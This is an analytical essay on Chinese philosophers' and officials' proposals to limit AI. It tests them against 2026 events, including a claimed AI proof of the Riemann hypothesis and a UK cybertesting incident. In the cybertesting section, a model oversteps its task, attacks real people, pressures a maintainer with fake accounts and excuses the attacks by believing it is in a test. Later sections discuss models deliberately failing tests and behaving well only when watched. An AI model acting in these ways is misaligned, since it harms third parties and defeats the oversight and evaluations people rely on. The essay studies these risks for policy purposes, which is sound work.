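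Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in writing in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easier to test because it concerns a single decision, so each side knows what would break it, whereas "always under human control" could cover anything from a chatbot to an army. In July, in the same interview as Liang, Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies had said that everyone agrees people must be in charge of AI, but countries are far from agreeing on where they need control, how much of it, or how to achieve it. With weapons, outsiders can also hardly verify whether a person or a machine made the final decision to attack, because armies work in secret.

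## What each proposal would permit or forbid today

In 2026 AI proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and a model in a British safety test acted against real people. Nobody had shown that either system was self-aware. The Chinese proposals set different triggers for limiting AI, so they would treat these two events very differently.

| Proposal | What triggers the limit | Who decides | How it is enforced | What is exempt |
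|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Very broad abilities combined with the power to reflect on and change its own rules | A world political order with expert committees | A world constitution, with a self-destruct program as a fallback | Any AI without self-awareness, however powerful |
| Jiang | A danger that people can foresee before research starts | Society; he names no body | Refusing the technology, or refusing to subsidise it | Technologies a country has to pursue, including AI |
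| Wei Hui | Research that imitates human consciousness | Legislators | A law modelled on the one for cloning | Calculation, reasoning and memory |
| Liu | Serious dispute over a high-risk field | National or international licensing authorities | Licences, tracing codes, lifelong bans and one world law | Research outside high-risk fields |
| Wei Yidong | A machine that really has a mind | Mainly engineers | Advice and an ethical norm, with strict limits if necessary | Machines that only imitate a mind |
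| Zeng | Progress towards superintelligence before anyone can make it safe | An international institution | Not specified | AI that remains a tool |
| Government principle | Risk, graded by a system's intelligence, use and scale | Regulators and institutions' own ethics committees | Reviews, logs, emergency controls and existing laws | No level of ability is forbidden |

All of them would let most AI continue. A hospital could keep its scan-reading software under any of these rules.

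The proposals differ most in how they handle uncertainty. Under Zhao's ban, inspectors have no ground for stopping a machine if they can't tell whether it is able to reflect on itself. A law or norm against conscious machines would likewise give them no ground if they can't tell whether a machine is conscious. Liu and Zeng treat uncertainty as a reason to hold back. Liu says it is better to believe a warning of disaster than to dismiss it (宁可信其有). A company that wants to move quickly might therefore find Zhao's permanent ban easier to accept than Zeng's request for a slower pace.

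The proposals also apply to different things. Zhao and Wei Yidong focus on what a machine is, whereas Liu would license the experts who work on it. In a paper on existential risk, Zeng, Guan and colleagues want red lines that constrain both advanced AI and the "AI actors" behind it. Jiang's advice works only before research has begun, so it comes too late for the systems of 2026, and Jiang had exempted AI anyway.

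### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a strict limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) the standard estimate of it. There are 25 primes up to 100, for example, and the estimate gives about 29. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards,

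|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement. It was the second such result within months. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an internal OpenAI model had settled the Navier–Stokes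 problem, about the equations for moving fluids, in September.

Zhao's ban permits all this, and he had predicted it. In 2021 he wrote that AI would one day be able to answer questions such as Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, but that it would only be computing, because people had already put the thinking into these questions. That was a fair description of Fermat's theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s, but nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a machine to repeat. Claude did build on a great deal of human work, as human mathematicians also do.

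Zhao also wrote that current AI could not invent rules and was therefore not creative. Claude worked within Lean's fixed axioms and rules of inference, but it contributed an idea to the proof that people would call creative if a student had suggested it. If a new method of proof counts as a new rule, Zhao underestimated what AI without self-awareness could come to do. He may still be right if only a change to the axioms counts, though most human mathematicians never invent a rule in that sense either.

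Another of Zhao's arguments is weaker. He thought a machine would be trapped by a puzzle from Plato: to find an answer, one must be able to recognise it, but anyone who can recognise it seems to know it already. Mathematics offers a way out because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A model can search for a proof it doesn't yet know by trying many steps without knowing which will work, while the proof checker Lean rejects the ones that don't follow.

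Wei Hui would also have allowed the work, because his proposal permitted AI to reason. The work fits Wei Yidong's position too, because he accepts machines with creative powers. A committee applying the Chinese ethics rules would have had little reason to object to a project in pure mathematics.

For Liu, the risk lies in what such a model might prove next. The Riemann hypothesis is not ruin-causing knowledge, but a fast way to factor very large numbers might be closer to it, because much of the encryption that protects banks and power companies relies on factoring being hard. An authority couldn't tell in advance which kind of theorem a model would find, so it would have to license the people who run the model. But if it required licences only for strong AI in Wang Yanyu's sense, meaning AI that sets its own goals, Alpöge probably wouldn't have needed one, because he set the goal himself.

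Zeng's proposal is the hardest to apply. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) noted that some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence. Zeng defines superintelligence as surpassing people in all aspects, and a proof is evidence about only one aspect. But he also expects many of a superintelligence's thoughts to be incomprehensible to people, and 17 million lines of code without an explanatory paper are fairly close to incomprehensible.

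The speed of the advance supports Zeng more than the result does. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis that summer, but improved a related result. The hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation, called zeros, all lie on one line, and the model raised the proportion known to do so from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. Anthropic published this on 10 August, and Alpöge announced the full proof 102 days later. In 2023 Zeng told Shen that each step forward in AI technology needs a matching step in ethics and safety. Safety researchers would find it hard to take such a step every three months.

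Computer-checked proofs are an exception to Liu's point that less able people can't detect the tricks of more able ones, because a fairly small program can verify the work of a much more capable system. People can accept the Riemann proof without trusting Claude or reading the code. Nobody has a comparable way to check what a model will do once it has internet access.

### The test that affected real people

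In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into computer networks. It asked Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

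Zhao's ban would not have applied, because nobody had shown that the model was self-aware. The test is a serious problem for his claim that people can control any machine without self-awareness. He could reply that people kept control, since they investigated and changed the tests. But they did so only after the event, which would have been little help if the attack had succeeded.

Zhao could also argue that the model was closer to his line than it seemed, because it reasoned about the limits of its own task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation to find out why the model behaved this way. The model often concluded that its targets were only part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.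 The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

Interpreting a rule in one's own favour is different from rewriting it. But Zhao doesn't specify how much a system may reason about its rules before it counts as reflecting on them, so an inspector enforcing the ban would have to decide.

The limits proposed by Wei Hui and Wei Yidong would not have applied to the incident, for the same reason as Zhao's, although Wei Yidong also calls for more human supervision of the machines he allows. Jiang's exception would probably have covered the model. An AI that can break into networks has military uses, so a government could easily say its rivals left it no choice.

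Liu's scheme would have applied most directly if the authority had classed this kind of work as high-risk. Licensed experts would have had to examine the possible consequences beforehand, and they should have noticed the risk of giving a model with hacking skills an internet connection and no safeguards. Once they found the danger, they would have had to change or interrupt the work. AISI did some of this without a licence. It published a report on 4 August, no longer turns on internet access by default, and has improved its monitoring and the barriers around its tests.

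Liu would still see the incident as typical of what he calls the high-speed train dilemma (动车困境), in which people who discover a mistake in a technology rarely stop to correct it. They carry on, arguing and making corrections along the way. He also warns that frontier technology increasingly allows minor figures, and even robots, to make enormous mistakes. But if his licence covered only AI that forms its own goals, it might not have applied to Mythos 5, which was still trying to retrieve the data that the testers had asked for. A licence based on hacking ability would have been more useful.

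The test shows how two of Zeng's demands can conflict. He wants developers to find weaknesses by attacking their own models, but he also says that nobody should lower safeguards for fear that they reduce a model's capabilities. To find the worst a model can do, a tester may have to remove its safeguards temporarily. The two demands are compatible only if the test environment can contain the model without its safeguards, and AISI's environment failed to do that in July.

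The Chinese government's principle at least covers what went wrong, since the system was outside human control for a time, and applying it doesn't require a theory of the machine's mind. China's rules don't govern a British test, but a Chinese institute planning a similar one would have to give its ethics committee a risk assessment and an emergency plan. A careful committee would ask about the internet connection, though a less careful one might approve the project because the target network was only a simulation.

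### What models can report about themselves

To enforce Zhao's ban, a regulator would need better evidence of self-awareness than a model's fluent descriptions of its own thoughts. Several experiments since 2025 have compared models' self-reports with facts researchers could check independently.

The most direct was by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, published in October 2025. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. Lindsey recorded the numbers when the model processed a particular word and subtracted the average for many other words. The difference, v, served as a numerical signature of the concept. He then added it to the model's internal state h during an unrelated conversation:

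h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the signal. Lindsey told the model that he might plant a thought in it and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never reported one. In the successful trials, it reported the planted thought before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

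In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier internal state, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a false reason for it. The model apparently relied on something about its earlier state as well as the text, but it was easy to fool.

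Models can also misdescribe their own work when nobody has interfered with them. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had evidently learned to explain addition from people but learned a different way of doing it.

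Language models do better at describing their habits. In January 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which it always chose the riskier option, without stating that preference. The model then described its attitude to risk as bold. Other models could sometimes report that their training had given them a hidden behaviour, but usually couldn't identify what would trigger it, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

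In early 2026 Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues planted concepts in Qwen, an open Chinese model, and asked whether it noticed anything. It almost always answered no, but its middle layers carried a clear signal that something had been planted, which faded in the last layers. When the team gave the model accurate information about how such introspection might work, its detection rate rose from under 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point.

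None of these models crossed Zhao's line in the experiments. Noticing a planted concept is a limited form of self-monitoring, well short of questioning one's own purpose. None of the researchers tested whether a model could examine and replace its own rules. Qin's proposed test wouldn't test this either, because it is meant to detect self-preservation.

The results don't show that today's models are below the line either. Lindsey found that the most capable models generally did best, and far more capable ones have appeared since. The Qwen experiment also suggests a low score may reflect how the examiner asks the question. A regulator who had tested Qwen only with the first set of instructions would have concluded that it had almost no such ability.

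### A machine that fails on purpose

An examiner can deal with accidental failures by repeating the test. Suppose a model has the ability in question but shows it in only 20 per cent of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails all n of them is

0.8ⁿ

That is about 11 per cent after 10 trials and 1 per cent after 20. However, the calculation assumes that the model isn't trying to fail. In the debate that Wen Hui Bao reported, Jiang warned that some machines might fail the Turing test on purpose. No number of failures would show that such a machine was unable to pass.

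Failing the test on purpose takes a good deal of ability, though. The machine would have to recognise the test, know which answer would get it into trouble and prefer to avoid that. A system that did this because it had thought about its own aims would already have much of the self-awareness that Zhao wants to forbid. Catching a system doing this would give examiners better evidence than a pass would, but they would still have to rule out a simpler explanation, such as training that taught the model to deny having thoughts.

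Examiners probably can't tell which explanation is right from conversation alone, so they would need access to the model's internal workings. The Qwen experiment is encouraging because the researchers found a signal that the model's answers had denied, but they had planted it and knew what to look for. Nobody knows what a model's decision to replace its own aims would look like inside a neural network. Developers would also have to let examiners inspect their models, which Zhao's proposal doesn't discuss.

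The British test raised a milder version of Jiang's problem. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its repeated tests and more often remarked that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the models behaved well because they noticed the test, their good results are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Believing it was in a test had the opposite effect on Mythos 5, which used that belief as an excuse to attack real people.

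Even with good evidence, someone would have to declare that a machine had crossed the line. In *人工意识*, a Peking University essay on artificial consciousness, Lin Zuoquan (2025) mentions surveys in which the public tended to think chatbots were conscious while experts tended to think they weren't. So a public vote and an expert committee might reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. Lin also asks whether AI might have a different kind of consciousness from ours. If so, Wei Hui's law against imitating human consciousness might not cover it, and a test modelled on people could miss it.

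Regulators can base limits on a model's conduct without first settling whether it has a mind. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. Under such a rule, a regulator could have delayed the release of a model like Mythos 5 after the July test. The rule wouldn't enforce Zhao's ban, since a self-aware machine that behaved well would pass. It could also miss a machine that behaved well only while people were watching.

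## Why the proposals have had little effect on policy

China's main laws, plans and official speeches on AI up to early December 2026 contain no ban on self-aware machines, no limit on AI capabilities and no pause in research. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, encourages general AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's review of all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, identifies the call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development" as the newest element. The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term (通用人工智能) can mean something less ambitious than AGI. But the planners also want a brain-inspired general intelligence system, and they do not include the stopping point at consciousness that Wei Hui proposed. On safety, they ask for better registration of algorithms, security assessments, and a system of monitoring,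 early warning and emergency response.

President Xi came closer to the philosophers' question on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked how people should get along with thinking machines, and answered that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and always under human control. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability", whereas Zeng Yi would have asked for slower development. In the Chinese text of the speech, Xi adds that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must complete their safeguards against loss of control (失控).

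None of these documents mentions Zhao's ban or Liu's licences. Officials may have considered such ideas in private and rejected them, or they may never have heard of them. There is no draft AI law from which a cap could have been removed, since in March the legislature's Standing Committee promised only more research on AI legislation. Officials and their advisers have published reasons for promoting AI and for regulating it as they do, and why they have not adopted the philosophers' proposals can only be inferred from those reasons.

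### Competition with the United States

In 2018 the Standing Committee, which passes most of China's national laws, invited Tan Tieniu to lecture on AI. Tan was a computer-vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the lecture (Tan 2018, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*), he called it a popular misconception that robots will rule the world within 30 years and enslave people, and warned that such misconceptions would harm the development of AI.

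This dismisses a forecast, but someone who rejects the forecast could still want a ban as a precaution. Tan mentioned neither a ban nor Zhao, whose long essay had appeared earlier that year. But he called all-round human-level intelligence in machines the field's "grand ultimate goal" and described the move from narrow to general AI as inevitable. Legislators who believed him would have had little reason to consider a cap.

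Towards the end of the lecture, Tan compared China with the United States, which had 2,039 AI companies to China's 1,040 and led by 1,325 to 248 on one measure of high-quality papers. He saw the recent American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, as evidence of how dangerous it was to depend on foreign technology. He told the legislators that China also needed to catch up in AI law, but he ended by urging the country to "run at top speed to win the Intelligence Era". Tan was making Lin Longnian's argument about falling behind, with figures, to an audience that could act on it.

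The government has since set targets for rapid adoption. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", aims for a penetration rate above 70 per cent for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and above 90 per cent by 2030. Officials are to tolerate trial and error in applications, and young researchers are to have more room to explore "uncharted territories". A delay of a few decades matters a great deal to a ministry that has to report on its progress in two years, even if it hardly matters to humanity, as Liu argued in 2020.

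American restrictions add to the pressure. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since the United States and its partners limited China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies have partly got round these limits by renting computing power in data centres abroad, which politicians in Washington have also tried to stop. A government trying to overcome a slowdown imposed from abroad is unlikely to ask its own laboratories to slow down further. No official has given this reason in reply to Zeng or Liu, but the inference seems safe.

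Competition explains why there has been no slowdown much better than it explains why Zhao's ban has not been adopted. A country could put AI agents in 90 per cent of its offices without building a machine that reflects on its own rules, and Zhao would not object. China's planners also do not seem to be staking everything on superintelligence. Caixin's March commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone of the plan "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 leading language models. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati expected the planners to bet heavily on self-reliance and on spreading AI through the economy. If those are their priorities, China would lose little by giving up self-aware machines.

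A country that is behind might even gain from a cap. If an American laboratory is six months ahead and both countries must stop at the same level, the Chinese laboratory catches up six months later. It would gain only if the cap bound both sides equally, and Chinese leaders have reason to doubt that it would. In Shanghai, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to prevent "new historical injustice". Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took his presence there as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. A government that thinks the existing chip controls are meant to hold it back will probably suspect the same of a global limit on AI, especially one that its rival helps to write.

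### Present harms and particular uses

Some Chinese lawyers would oppose a cap even without a rival to worry about. Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, argues in *中國人工智能立法*, published in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century in June 2026, that "risk anxiety" (風險焦慮) should not lead China's AI legislation. He separates what a system can do (能) from how well it understands and judges (智). In his view, many of today's dangers come from systems that are very capable but have poor judgement, and the law should match both qualities to the task (事). For example, a program that transcribes speech needs little judgement, while one that advises a court needs a great deal, must be able to explain itself, and should leave value judgements to people.

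Sun also accuses worried people of a mistake about probability. They imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, although several events are usually much less likely to happen together than any one of them alone. He is right about the arithmetic. If five independent disasters each have a 20 per cent chance, the chance of all five is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03 per cent

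But a legislator also needs to know the chance of at least one, which is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

Liu and Zeng don't need several disasters to coincide. One irreversible loss of control would be enough for their argument.

Sun and Zhao disagree most sharply about self-correction. Sun counts it as a sign of progress when an AI system can rate the reliability of its own judgements and correct them, because this narrows the gap between ability and understanding. Zhao would see this as a step towards the reflection he wants to forbid. A medical program that detects that its judgement may be unreliable and calls a doctor is safer than one that doesn't, so a ban on self-examination would need to exempt this kind. Zhao could reply that checking an answer is different from questioning one's aims, but a law would have to define the boundary between them.

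In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (July 2026), two other lawyers, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University, propose a similar approach, with rules for particular sectors first and a national AI law once conditions allow. For now, they would prioritize removing legal barriers to AI development and filling gaps in the law on data, intellectual property and liability. They also want clear safety "red lines" but don't say what these should forbid. The five-year plan also emphasizes the present, and the only specific dangers that *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found in it are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

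China's preference for regulating uses is well documented, but it only partly explains why China has no cap, because the preference itself needs explaining. A likely reason for it is that regulators learn from cases, such as the deepfake cases in Chinese courts, and no court has dealt with a machine known to be self-aware. The articles by Sun and by Zhi and Dai are too recent to have caused decisions made between 2017 and 2025, though they may influence the law that China eventually writes.

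China sometimes bans a kind of work, not just particular uses of a technology. Its 2021 criminal ban on implanting gene-edited embryos followed the scientist He Jiankui's announcement in November 2018 that gene-edited babies had been born. Legislators had a specific act to ban and a scandal to respond to, but no comparable act or scandal has involved AI self-awareness. A serious accident might change their minds, but Jiang argued that people should decide before AI becomes dangerous.

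### The Marxist objection

Yuan, a scholar at Sun Yat-sen University's School of Marxism, names Zhao among the thinkers who fear that AI could end human history. Yuan argues that AI cannot surpass people in every respect or rule them, because it is incapable of practice (实践), the Marxist term for the purposeful activity by which people change the world and themselves. In his view, AI carries out instructions without purposes of its own, creates nothing outside the limits of its algorithms and doesn't know what it is doing, as when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing it was playing Go.

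Yuan thinks the effects of AI depend mainly on who owns it. Under capitalism, he expects owners to use AI to exploit workers and then replace them, while the rich give themselves superhuman abilities and rival states fight with intelligent weapons. Under socialism, he expects AI to give everyone more free time, and he considers the remaining risks small and controllable. He thinks China's system has already removed the causes of the major risks, so the country should seize the opportunity to develop AI.

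The people who write the rules show little sign of accepting all this, though an official who did would see no need for a cap. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, warned in 2024 that AI might become self-aware and try to seize control, which Yuan considers impossible. The *Qiushi* commentary of July 2026 shares his view of AI as an extension of human powers, but calls for more regulation on that basis. Officials seem able to use Marxist vocabulary to support either conclusion, much as Liu used it to criticise reckless technology by blaming the Western market economy.

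The United States has no cap on AI either, and Marxism does not explain its absence there. In November 2026, President Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments probably have no cap for a shared reason, such as their rivalry or the difficulty of defining the limit.

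Yuan's argument also fits poorly with China's own economy. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot build many of the country's leading models, so if ownership is what matters, as he argues, the dangers he attributes to capitalism could arise in China too. And public ownership doesn't prevent accidents. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 belonged to the Soviet state.

### Proposals that are hard to enact

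Even an official who agreed with Zhao would have difficulty turning the ban into a regulation, because examiners don't know how to detect the kind of reflection he would forbid. Sun explains that since nobody can directly judge whether AI has a real mind, the law can only test its observable behavior as a substitute. Officials don't object to thresholds as such, and TC260 suggested one for registering powerful systems. But the philosophers have offered no number or test that an official could use as a limit.

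The other obstacle is that Zhao, Liu and Zeng all rely on a world institution to enforce their proposals, and the two countries that matter most, China and the United States, don't agree on its purpose. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Their positions had changed little by November. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, sees a deeper difficulty in the lack of an agreed measure of the danger, comparable to the blast of a nuclear weapon. American officials and companies emphasise existential risk from the most advanced models, Europeans emphasise ethics, and China presents AI safety as a public good that a few countries shouldn't monopolise. Dong considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary and would let different systems of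 governance compete and learn from each other. Under that arrangement, a country could adopt Liu's licences, but no one could require other countries to do the same.

China has helped to found an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its legislators ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). In July, Xi had presented the organisation as a response to developing countries' call for help with AI development and governance. In the same speech, he promised them 5,000 training places and new centres for applying AI, but he did not mention any power to inspect laboratories or stop their work. The organisation could host talks on limits, but its founders have given members more reason to expect access to AI than restrictions on it.

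Poor design can't be the whole explanation, though, because Liu's licences could begin in China alone. The government already requires approval for laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, so it knows how to license risky research, but it hasn't licensed AI experts. Wang and Zhang's mixed panels resemble the ethics committees that China now requires. Both schemes are workable, but licences would hold up many more projects and could end careers. The panels have come closer to adoption, which suggests that competition and the burden on research matter more than whether officials could apply a rule.

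### Who advises the government

The choice of lecturers on AI suggests that officials hear little from scholars in the history, sociology and philosophy of science. At its study sessions on AI, the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, heard the computer scientist Gao Wen in October 2018 and the AI researcher Zheng Nanning in April 2025. The Standing Committee heard Tan. Liu's complaint that these fields are marginal is weaker evidence, because it is about their standing within academic disciplines. People who have spent their careers building AI are likely to see its problems as reasons for better research, and Tan asked for social research partly to free the public from "misunderstanding of and panic towards AI".

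At the annual political meetings of March 2026, policymakers heard a fear much like Zhao's, but with a very different remedy. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents", and a delegate from China Telecom described AI-written malicious code. All three recommended using AI for cyber defence. This may well be good advice, but following it would mean buying more AI, and two of the three lead companies that sell cyber defence.

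In its AI Plus plan, the State Council asks researchers in philosophy and the social sciences to study how AI affects human judgement and ethics, and to develop a theory of "AI for good" (智能向善). Meanwhile, it wants AI to provide emotional comfort and companionship, a use that worried Wang and Zhang. The government is thus inviting philosophers to help make AI beneficial after deciding to spread it everywhere, whereas Jiang wanted them to take part in that decision.

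Better access probably wouldn't have changed much. Zhao and Zhi work for the same state academy, and Zhi's advice is far closer to current policy. Gao, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of autonomous machine consciousness, and Zeng, who sits on the national committee on AI governance, had the scientific standing and official connections that most philosophers lack. Gao and his colleagues didn't ask for a halt, and Zeng has asked for a slower pace but hasn't obtained one.

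### Signs of partial influence

Officials have become more concerned about keeping AI under control. In March 2026, the premier's annual work report called for better AI governance for the first time. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that Li Lecheng, then minister of industry, said AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people". It also traces the plan's wording on early warning and emergency response to remarks Xi made at the Politburo session of April 2025. This concern has led to more monitoring and review but has not so far changed the pace or direction of development.

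The clearest link to Zhao is in a 2025 paper by Weng, a doctoral student at the Party School, who warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident". A state fund for social science supported the work. Weng recommends ordinary measures such as audits and backup systems, but goes much further in planning for the worst case. Designers would treat extreme scenarios as certain and give every important system a physical cut-off independent of its software. AI would be subject to the rule that loss of control means self-destruction (失控即自毁), which sounds much like Zhao's detonator. Models that can write code by themselves would face a monthly "cognitive audit", and developers would bear lifelong responsibility for extreme risks.

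Weng would also let the authorities respond globally if one region detected an extreme danger. They could freeze the relevant functions of every similar system on earth until inspectors had cleared them. For example, if a model in Singapore began copying itself onto outside computers, companies in Shanghai and California would have to switch off the same ability in theirs. This would be a real but narrow pause. It would fail for models that people had already downloaded, and a country might raise a false alarm to halt a competitor. Weng even suggests that a group of people live entirely apart from AI so that it can't learn how they think, an idea borrowed from the "Wallfacers" of Liu Cixin's science-fiction novels.

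Yet Weng insists that preparing for the worst case does not restrict technical progress, and objects that fixed safety thresholds can hold technology back. The paper cites Zhao's 2018 essay for its worries that people will grow apart and that humanity will lose its leading position, but doesn't discuss his proposed ban. Weng cites Bostrom on the danger that AI will improve itself beyond human control, and a paper by the American researcher Dario Amodei and colleagues on badly specified goals. Zhao is one source among several, and a student's article in a policy journal does not establish the Party School's position.

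State media have also published calls for restraint, most notably a *People's Daily* interview with Zeng in January 2026. Officials evidently don't treat the subject as forbidden, so censorship is a poor explanation for the lack of a cap. But six months later *China Daily* printed opposing advice, Zhi and Dai's call to remove barriers to AI, with a note that their views were not necessarily its own. Publication shows that editors found an argument acceptable, and perhaps useful abroad, where China wants a reputation for responsibility.

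### Philosophers, scientists and foreign debates

Judging by the rest of its list, TC260 probably took its warning about self-aware AI from sources other than Zhao, although he had written about the danger six years earlier. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or unduly increase its own power. That September, TC260 warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power. These are standard worries in the international debate on AI safety, whereas Zhao wrote mostly about reflection, language and rules.

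Only the term "self-aware" suggests the philosophers' influence, and even that idea could have come from the 2021 paper by Gao, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues, or from films. Nobody can tell without the drafters' notes or earlier versions.

Officials would very probably have heard about loss of control even if no Chinese philosopher had written about it. Hawking raised it in Beijing in 2017, and Zeng and Huang signed the open letter of 2023. At Britain's AI safety summit that November, China joined the United States and other countries in a declaration that mentioned problems of control. Scientists and foreign debates are therefore enough to explain the official warnings. They explain Weng's paper less well, because it cites Zhao in its footnotes.
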